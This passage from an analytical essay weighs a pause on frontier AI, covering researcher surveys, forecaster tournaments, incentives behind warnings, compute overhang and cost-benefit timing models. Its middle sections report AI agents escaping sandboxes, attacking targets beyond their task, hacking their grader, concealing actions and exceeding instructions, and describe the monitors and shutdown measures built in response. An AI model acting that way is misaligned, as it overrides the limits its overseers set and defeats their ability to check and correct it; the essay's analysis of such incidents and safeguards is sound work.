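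Cowen offers a better explanation of the executives' motives. Drawing on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose, he argues that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk each sincerely believe that the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI, and that the world would be best off if his own company won. Someone who sincerely believes this could still design rules that favor his company and think he was serving the public. Cowen would rather see all the leading companies roughly tie.

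Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei is sincere and that an unrestrained race could make serious harm more likely. But he notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic. The company already runs the kind of tests and audits it wants the government to require of its rivals.

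Karpf mainly criticizes the plan to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. Banks, which Amodei cites as a precedent, admit supervisors only because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the AI evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, many will eventually apply to join the company. If Anthropic's backers fund equal salaries, the evaluators will depend on people who want the company to succeed. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

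METR's autumn assessment supports part of this criticism, since Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see, though readers still learned something new. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators. Amodei's November outline partly answers Karpf, because it would make evaluators a legal requirement. It would answer him more fully if the evaluators were paid from public funds or a levy that no single company controlled, and if a regulator could act on their findings.

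Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, raised a more general objection in a 2025 paper with her colleague Sarah Myers West. Societies developed limits on how much risk to accept from nuclear power and other dangerous technologies. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety groups have instead begun to set these limits themselves, citing an arms race and speculative existential risks. They believe the public should decide how much harm to human life is acceptable. Their objection applies directly to Amodei's later proposal that companies agree on common safety standards. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

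These objections concern who decides, so someone could accept all of them and still support a moratorium. Karpf suggests the Federal Trade Commission could already be much tougher on the companies. A public regulator with its own inspectors and the power to stop a training run would address most of his complaints, and the Sanders–Casar bill comes closer to that than Amodei's original plan. Sacks would like such a regulator even less, because he thinks product liability makes government approval unnecessary.

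If the government decides whether to pause AI, its regulators will have to measure the risk. Ibrahim (2026), in *Half the public wants to pause AI*, reports that half of American adults want to pause advanced AI, but asks why regulators should be better at measuring catastrophic risk than companies that struggle to do so themselves. They may well be worse, at least until they can hire experts and get access to the models, and could approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one. But companies that cannot measure the risk either have no good basis for saying that it is safe to continue, and unlike a regulator, they could lose customers by admitting that they do not know.

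## How much weight the warnings deserve

When neither companies nor regulators can measure a risk, most people fall back on the judgment of those who know the technology best. Campaigners for a moratorium encourage this whenever they mention Hinton's Nobel Prize. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The people giving the warnings understand AI.
2. Understanding AI helps a person foresee its effects.
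3. Neither money nor fame has distorted their judgment.
4. Their alarm should therefore make everyone else more alarmed.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell understand AI, but so does LeCun, who calls an AI takeover science fiction. Someone who quotes only the worried experts has picked the answer in advance, so surveys of the whole field are a better guide.

### What AI researchers expect

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported what was then the largest survey of its kind. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people answered. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 16 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. Yet 68 percent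 thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. Asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful, about 35 percent chose slower, 38 percent chose faster, and the rest chose the current speed. Many researchers therefore took the danger seriously without wanting a slowdown.

Only 15 percent of the people invited took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague and offering $50, and they found no sign of a large bias. The precaution was worthwhile because people who choose to attend to a subject can differ greatly from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50 percent when the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered nearly the same question.

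Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions invited "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how it would happen. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the survey asked about such outcomes in four different ways and got similar answers each time. This rules out the suspicion that one odd question produced the result, but it does not answer van Erven's objection, because people can give similar answers to all four questions without having a specific path to extinction in mind.

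The answers also contradict each other. One version of the question asked only about catastrophes that happen because people cannot control AI. These are a subset of all the catastrophes AI might cause, so they cannot be more likely, but the median estimate was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the broader question. Grace and colleagues had assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views. The narrower question probably gave people something more specific to picture. The forecast dates were inconsistent too. Respondents expected machines to beat people at every task by about 2047 but at every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation consists of tasks.

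Opinion seems to have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The comparison with the 35 percent in 2023 is rough, since the earlier question did not offer stopping as an answer.

### Why the experts disagree

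*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own, and also tended to think that the catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. People in the other saw AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The clusters overlap considerably. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent thought the risks were overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

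Only 21 percent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This idea is the general form of the argument behind Russell's coffee robot and Hinton's worry about subgoals. Respondents who knew it were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that much of the skepticism comes from not knowing the arguments.

If so, a large share of AI researchers are experts in building AI without being experts in this danger. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. In Field's own experiment, participants hardly changed their minds after reading a short passage, in some cases by Russell or Bill Joy. Five minutes of reading teaches little, but the result makes it doubtful that skeptics simply haven't heard the case.

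### Experts against forecasters

Perhaps the views of people who are good at prediction deserve more weight than those of people who are good at AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, compared the two groups in a tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on a particular danger or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent and the superforecasters at 0.38 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* acknowledges that few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading one another. About 42 percent of the experts, but only 9 percent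 of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a leading concern. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how the organizers recruited experts.

The institute later checked the 38 questions whose answers had become known. Four concerned AI. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes of those four a 24.6 percent chance, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had thought 8.6 percent likely and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Both groups had expected far too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

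This looks like a small victory for the experts. All four AI questions resolved in favor of fast progress, so anyone who expected it, for any reason, would have scored well. Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that people who did well on the short-run questions were neither more nor less worried about the long run than people who did badly.

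Experts have continued to underestimate AI. In the 2023 survey, they expected it to take 27 years for AI to solve a problem as hard as those on the Millennium Prize list. Three years later, in November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list, and the community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof. As late as 2025, experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave only a 60 percent chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In the spring of 2026, the same panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. METR announced a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)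 notes.

Knowing about AI evidently helps people predict what it will be able to do, though less than one might hope. These errors also matter for judging the danger, because experts think faster progress raises the risk. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10 percent if it is rapid. Someone who accepts those figures should move toward the higher one as AI keeps advancing sooner than forecast. However, the rapid scenario is demanding, since it requires machines to match the best people at both physical and mental work.

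### Hinton's record

Hinton made his best-known forecast in 2016, when he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

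Hinton's mistake about radiologists shows the limits of his expertise. He knew much more about image recognition than about running a hospital. Software did become very good at reading scans, but a radiologist also advises other doctors, decides which scan a patient needs and answers for the diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted the delay. Hinton has also erred in the other direction, since until 2023 he thought machines more intelligent than people were decades away.

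In September 2026 Jensen Huang said of Hinton to the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein, "All of his predictions have been wrong." This is false, because Hinton predicted for decades that neural networks would work, when most of his colleagues had given up on them, and his students trained the famous network of 2012 on Nvidia chips. Huang also said that Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied in the Guardian that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. He said that someone who hears that a bus has a 10 percent chance of crashing does not get on it. Constantin reports both sides of the exchange.

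Hinton's reply answers the charge about failed predictions. If humanity survives, a 10 percent estimate will not have been wrong, just as a doctor who warns of a 10 percent risk is not wrong if the patient recovers. For the same reason, nobody can check whether Hinton makes such estimates well. The bus analogy is less helpful as a guide to policy, because a passenger who waits for the next bus loses only a few minutes, while a society that refuses advanced AI might give up a great deal. Also, no individual can refuse on behalf of everyone else.

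In the same podcast, Huang said that AI laboratories should not ship products they cannot control. This is surprisingly close to Russell's position, and a government could act on it without deciding what probability Hinton should have given.

### What a guessed probability is worth

There are no past cases of superintelligence to count, so a figure like Hinton's expresses how worried he is after thinking about it. In September he told Australian radio that people were making such estimates on instinct and that nobody knows what number to give, as Wood reports. In 2024 he said that his own impression of the risk was above 50 percent, but that he quoted 10 to 20 percent to allow for the views of people who were less worried. If other experts adjust their figures in the same way, a survey of their estimates partly reflects the allowances they make for each other's views.

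The way people express these guesses can matter more than what they believe. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which showing college graduates the odds of other rare events lowered their estimates of existential risks from AI almost a million-fold. Researchers are used to numbers, so their answers probably wouldn't change as much, but it would be rash to base a policy on the difference between 5 and 10 percent.

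A rough guess can still be useful if the decision is the same across the plausible range. If stricter testing removed a tenth of the extinction risk, then with eight billion people alive it would save about 3 million lives on average using the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, and 24 million using the experts' 3 percent. Almost any testing program would be worthwhile at either figure. A policy that did as much harm as 10 million deaths would be worthwhile only at the experts' figure, so that decision depends on which estimate is right. The assumption that testing removes a tenth of the risk is also a guess, and is no easier to establish.

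The calculation is easy to abuse, because anyone can invent a tiny chance of an enormous disaster and demand that the world prevent it. Even a 0.001 percent chance of extinction works out to 80,000 expected deaths. So the figures deserve attention only if there is some reason to think the threat is real, and it matters whether the people who supply them have anything to gain.

### Who gains from a warning

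A warning is informative only if the speaker would be less likely to give it when there is no danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. An expert then warns of one, and such experts are three times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it isn't. The reader should now put the chance at about 6 percent. If the expert would have warned anyway, to win customers or attention, the figure should stay at 2 percent.

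A second, equally reliable expert would raise the estimate to nearly 16 percent, but only if they reached the same view independently. Hinton, Bengio and Russell have read the same research, talked to one another and written a paper together. The second and third names therefore add much less evidence than the first, and the four-hundredth signature on an open letter adds almost none.

Warnings from laboratories that sell AI are the hardest to weigh. Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that interest in p(doom) surged in September 2026 after a warning from Anthropic. A company that issues such a warning usually claims both that its product is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors, and that it may not be able to control the product, which ought to put customers off. In his September essay, Amodei claimed that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to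 10 years. He also admitted that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic. The admission deserves more trust than the claim about cures, because it is harder to see what he gained by making it.

The other side's interests are just as plain. A slowdown would hurt Huang's chip sales, and LeCun's new company depends on language models having serious limits. Safety researchers benefit when donors are frightened. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of their work, also funded one of the Forecasting Research Institute's studies of AI risk, and its staff helped choose the worried experts who took part. Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak freely, but his warnings have made him far more famous than his research did. Because motives are so mixed, evidence that outsiders can check deserves more weight than another opinion.

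### What the Hugging Face attack adds

The most important evidence of this kind comes from July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Amodei, who draws on METR's investigation, the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that graded their work.

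This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's remark that the agents did exactly what people had asked. It shows that present systems can pursue a goal well beyond the limits set for them, and can cooperate and conceal what they are doing. Hinton pointed out in the Guardian that rogue agents communicating with one another had seemed far-fetched only a few years earlier. "And it's all happened," he said. Part of it has happened, but nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and people remained in charge.

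As far as anyone can tell, the agents were trying to get a good grade. Their behavior fits Hinton's argument that a machine will seek control as a means to almost any end, but it does not show that a stronger machine would keep seeking control after getting its grade, or that people would be unable to contain it. Amodei's forecast that a similar swarm could soon take over the internet assumes that the agents will become more capable while staying as badly misaligned, which developers have been working to prevent. A single attack is also little evidence of how often agents misbehave. Companies run agents constantly, and outsiders do not know how many behave well or how many misbehave unnoticed.

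The attack did make one part of the debate look settled. In May and June 2026, shortly before it happened, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median answer was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the general public. The superforecasters had been skeptical about extinction, but they were, if anything, slightly more worried than the experts about harm on this scale. The remaining dispute is whether such harms could grow into a catastrophe that nobody recovers from.

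### What should change people's minds

In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to settle that dispute by argument. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Each side could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding did not explain the disagreement. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the worried group reasoned from the extinctions of large animals that followed the arrival of humans.

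Over the next thousand years, though, the skeptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, compared with the other side's 40 percent. Much of the disagreement was about when the harm would come. Some skeptics also found their own low figures alarming. One thought a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity and a 25 percent chance were both "too damn high" and called for the same policy.

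The institute also asked what each side would need to see by 2030. One of the best questions for both was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Skeptics who gave little weight to theory said that demonstrations like this would change their views. By that standard, the Hugging Face attack should have made them somewhat more worried. It should not have made them certain, because agents that break out in pursuit of a grade have not shown that they can survive people's efforts to remove them. For a sense of scale, in the institute's illustration of a useful question, a skeptic who begins at 1 percent goes to about 3.4 percent if the event happens and to 0.4 percent if it doesn't.

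A fault that keeps returning would give skeptics strong reason to take the warnings seriously. If developers train a model to stop deceiving them, and its more capable successor deceives them in a way their tests miss, then better engineering is not solving the problem, contrary to what LeCun expects. The evidence would be stronger still if outside evaluators found agents trying to keep their access or copies of themselves after a task was over, when they had nothing left to gain from it.

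The worried side should also say what results would reassure it. Participants in the worried group agreed that several more years of rapid progress without dangerous abilities such as self-copying would lower their estimates. Success in alignment research should count for more. Before training a model, a developer could publish how it expects the model to misbehave and how it will fix the fault, then let outsiders check the result with tests that the model cannot recognize as tests. If that worked for several increasingly capable models in a row, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to explain why it should fail at the next one. They would probably answer that the next one might be strong enough to win. They could give that answer however many models behaved well, so it cannot by itself justify near certainty of disaster.

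## What a delay would gain and what it would cost

Delaying AI by a year makes nobody safer unless people use the year to reduce the danger. In the meantime, people die of diseases that more advanced AI might have helped to cure.

### What researchers could do with the time

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause would achieve little because he could not see how anyone would use the extra time. That year's models could not act as coherent agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He wrote that slowing down to study their alignment felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models cheat, deceive and break into computers, so researchers can study these faults directly.

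His argument rests on the fact that a pause adds time only at the stage where it happens. If developers had stopped for six months after GPT-4, researchers would have had six more months to study GPT-4. Every later model would have arrived six months later, but researchers would have had no extra time to study each one.

But some useful work does not depend on how strong the models are. Governments could have spent six months of 2023 hiring inspectors and drafting licensing rules, and they would be better prepared now. In 2029, someone may also use the same argument against Amodei's own plan, saying that the models of 2026 were too weak to teach anything important. Yudkowsky and Soares already say something similar.

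The AI researcher Nora Belrose went further and argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) starts from much the same idea as Amodei's, that researchers learn to align models by trying a method, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. She thought a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which they could already align pretty well. As evidence, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose model to study and turned to theory. In her view little of that work proved useful, and one of her examples was the research program behind Russell's off-switch game.

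Her history is a good argument against a long halt when researchers have little left to learn from existing models. It is a weaker argument against a halt in 2026. She found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face clearly could be, so researchers would have plenty to do if they had to work with today's models for an extra year.

Belrose also expected a pause to push research underground and into less careful countries. She doubted that governments could agree on a worldwide pause, and feared that an authority strong enough to enforce one might become a permanent tyranny. She referred readers to essays by Matthew Barnett and Quintin Pope on that danger.

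### How a halt can end in a jump

Belrose's other main objection was overhang, which applies even if researchers use the time well. Suppose the largest training run uses three times as much compute each year, so successive models need 1, 3 and 9 units. A government forbids the second run but lets companies keep installing chips. When the ban ends a year later, they can go straight from the 1-unit model to the 9-unit one. The 9-unit model arrives no later than it would have without the ban, and researchers have had no chance to find faults in a 3-unit model first.

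Belrose calculated the effect of better chips alone. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. At that rate it would grow only about 32 percent during a one-year halt, so any large jump after a short halt would have to come from more chips or better training methods. Companies might buy fewer chips while they could not train models, but they would still need them to serve customers.

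A very short pause largely avoids the problem. If compute triples every year, two weeks add about 4 percent. A longer moratorium can avoid a jump by limiting chips as well as training, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data center construction, which would restrict the growth of compute more directly than a ban on training would. But companies could still train in the data centers they already have and replace old chips with better ones. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht thinks supporters of such moratoria have misjudged the politics even if they are right about the risks.

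Governments could also end a halt in stages. In the example, they could allow a 3-unit run in the first year after the ban and a 9-unit run in the second, which would delay the sequence by a year without skipping a step. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage this, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and voters would be arguing about when to lift it. The unused chips would also remain a temptation. Pacing has the same weakness, because an overhang builds up for as long as a speed limit holds developers below what their chips allow.

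A moratorium that doesn't limit chips might still be worth having. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing and responsible scaling, supports one kind of ban even if it did nothing at first about hardware or more efficient algorithms, because it would show other countries how seriously the government took the threat. The essay contrasts this with a pause by executive order, which the next party in power would probably overturn. This distinction seems right, since companies have a strong reason to stock up on chips during a pause that everyone expects to end soon.

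The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make superintelligence a serious topic with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he imagines an extreme case in which a halt lasts until consumer hardware can run a dangerous model, after which nobody could control who had one.

### What OpenAI did with its two pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short to create much of an overhang, but they show what one developer did with the time. OpenAI began the first pause because of the Hugging Face attack in July and early signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack. Right after the attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks.

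Engineers used the time to strengthen the sandboxes and attack their own defenses to find weak points. Their monitoring had concentrated on the work they considered riskiest, and they extended it to all reinforcement learning and testing in which the stronger models use tools. The new system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases on for more thorough automated investigation. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, and staff are expected to stop the run if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30.

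Some of this monitoring relies on a model's written reasoning. Pachocki said that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The monitoring also uses about 20 percent as much compute as the work it covers, and OpenAI will not charge customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitoring will keep using this compute after the pause, so the safeguards may slow development more in the long run than the two-week pause did.

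After the pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and worked on smaller ones. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattack.

On September 20, a research agent got limited internet access from inside its sandbox. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The monitoring worked, but the isolation that engineers had been strengthening since July still had a gap.

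OpenAI announced a second pause on September 25. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one case in which agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The pause covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by the company's latest models, but left ChatGPT running. OpenAI later said the pause ran from September 20 to October 1.

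OpenAI said it would end this pause only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it judged for itself when it had met that condition. During the pause, it proposed its rule that developers should document safety before continuing a run, but it called a full safety case, a complete argument from evidence about the risk, an "aspirational north star".

By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without an internet connection. A job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and for research work the company can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

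Both pauses mainly produced better containment and monitoring. Engineers knew roughly what to fix, so they made real progress in a few weeks. Learning why an agent tries to get out is much harder. OpenAI abandoned the training run behind the September escape and planned a new one with more alignment work, although its reward system had already penalized such escapes. Belrose had argued that because training acts on everything inside the network, it would almost surely weed out a model's harmful plans. The escape is evidence that penalizing a behavior may not remove it, though a single case does not refute her.

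Developers can do some of this work without stopping. Anthropic reviewed the records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had escaped. 北京商报 reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused nonessential training. A pause helps most when it frees people for such work, or when continuing would be dangerous until the work is done. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to need more pauses.

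### How much risk a year must remove

Bostrom objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe. He instead compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive.

Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all these deaths. Delaying it by a year would then lead to about 60 million deaths, or 0.75 percent of the eight billion people now alive. For them, the delay breaks even if it cuts the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. If safety work during that year cuts the risk from 10 percent to 9, it saves 80 million lives on average, 20 million more than are lost to the delay. If the risk falls only to 9.5 percent, the work saves 40 million, 20 million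 fewer than are lost.

The exact threshold is slightly lower, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. With a 10 percent risk and no delay, 90 percent of people survive. With a one-year delay, 99.25 percent live to see the launch, and the same 90 percent survive overall if the risk has fallen to 9.32 percent. The table gives the threshold for other starting risks, including the extinction estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament.

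| Risk without the delay | Risk after a year must be below | Share of the risk the year must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | Not achievable | More than all of it |
| 3% (experts) | 2.27% | 24% |
| 10% | 9.32% | 7% |
| 50% | 49.62% | 0.8% |

Someone who agrees with the superforecasters about the risk from AI cannot justify a year's delay for the sake of people now alive, even if it would make AI perfectly safe. For someone who puts the risk at 50 percent, almost any progress on safety during that year would justify the delay.

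These figures assume enormous medical benefits. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of deaths, a cut of about 0.075 points would be enough. Hospitals might take years to adopt the new treatments, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but slow adoption would not by itself reduce the number of lives lost to a delay, because each stage of the rollout would also start a year later.

The number of lives lost also depends on how long a moratorium actually delays superintelligence. A two-week delay would mean about 2.4 million more deaths, and would break even if it cut the risk of human extinction by 0.03 percentage points. OpenAI's pauses probably led to far fewer deaths, since the company moved most of the affected computing power to other models and its rivals carried on.

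A delay might also raise the risk, through overhang or because less careful developers take the lead. If the risk rose from 10 percent to 11, a year's delay would lead to 80 million more deaths on average, in addition to the 60 million from ordinary causes. Nobody would know beforehand whether a delay would raise or lower the risk. A delay with a 60 percent chance of cutting the risk to 8 percent and a 40 percent chance of raising it to 11 leaves an average risk of 9.2 percent, which is barely low enough to outweigh the 60 million deaths during the year.

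The calculation changes most if future generations count, because extinction would also prevent people from being born later. If humanity could otherwise flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of that future, and cutting the risk of extinction by a ten-millionth of a percentage point would make up for it. The deaths during the delay hardly affect the result, which depends mainly on whether waiting makes extinction less likely.

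Delaying advanced AI might not reduce the total risk to humanity, because superintelligence could protect people from other disasters. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives engineered organisms and molecular nanotechnology as examples of such threats. It concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with all the other threats combined, and to raise it otherwise. If those other threats had a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to offset them.

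### Why the published models disagree

Bostrom reached very different conclusions in 2003 and 2026. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he considered how many people could live if humanity settled other galaxies, and how many of those lives each moment of delay would forgo. He concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. That result depends almost entirely on giving possible future people the same weight as people now alive.

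His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. In a note posted online with the paper, he said he had planned to analyze the other view too, but had left it for future work that "might never get done". So the two papers do not contradict each other, and the second does not establish what someone who cares about future generations should do.

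The simplest model in the 2026 paper compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If they survive the launch, medicine would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, and they could expect about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33 percent. The 97 percent limit therefore depends on a cure for aging and on treating 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40.

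It also depends on ruling out a later launch. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk at the start, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If t comes out negative, people should launch at once. Waiting is pointless when safety work achieves almost nothing, unless the risk is so extreme that launching is never worthwhile. When the work goes very quickly, a short wait is enough. The longest waits come in between.

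The best delay depends heavily on the death rate used in this formula. Bostrom sets the yearly rate, m₀, at 2.5 percent, because a constant rate of one in 40 gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But only about 0.75 percent of people die each year, because the world's population is fairly young. The table shows the best delay at each rate if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year.

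| Risk at the start | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | About 5 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |

The lower rate is more realistic for a delay of a few years. Over decades, the death rate would rise as people now alive grew older, so the longest delays in the last column are probably too long. At a starting risk of 10 percent, the assumed death rate alone determines whether it is better to launch immediately or wait several years. The amount that safety work achieves each year matters just as much, but nobody has measured it.

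Bostrom also asks when a pause would do the most good. In his more detailed model, researchers make moderate progress until the first system capable of superintelligence exists, then very rapid progress for some weeks or months because they can study the system itself, until the easy problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": develop the system quickly, then wait a few months or years before releasing it widely.

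This supports Amodei's view that time with strong models is worth more than time with weak ones. But Bostrom assumes the burst of progress would happen, and it would come when the system was also most dangerous to study. He expects researchers to keep the system in a constrained environment, but OpenAI's agents got out of theirs twice in one summer and autumn. He also assumes, in his model of safety testing, that a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20 percent of the time, but one that recognized the tests might pass all of them.

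Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself when a rival catches up. It is also likely to be short, because he puts any current lead at a few months. He warns that pausing too early could make people less willing to accept a pause when they need one. That is a reason to time a pause carefully, but a government that waits for the perfect moment could easily miss it.

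The best launch date also differs from person to person. Old and sick people gain more from an early launch because they may not live to see a late one, while young and healthy people have time to wait. Yet in *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65 and finds the case for speeding up abhorrent. Bostrom's model is compatible with his view, because a person who expects a launch to be fatal has no reason to hurry, whatever their age.

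Even a model that counts future generations can favor launching superintelligence while some risk remains. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching against other dangers that build up while humanity waits. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the AI risk by no more than the other dangers would add. If those dangers come to 0.1 percent a year and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, humanity should wait about 22 years for an initial AI risk of 10 percent to fall to roughly 1 percent. With other inputs, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept still greater risks, so better safety methods might encourage them to launch sooner.

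In the main example of "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones assumes that AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction each year people use it. Waiting does not make AI any safer in this example, so a temporary pause would gain nothing, and the only decision is when to switch AI off for good.

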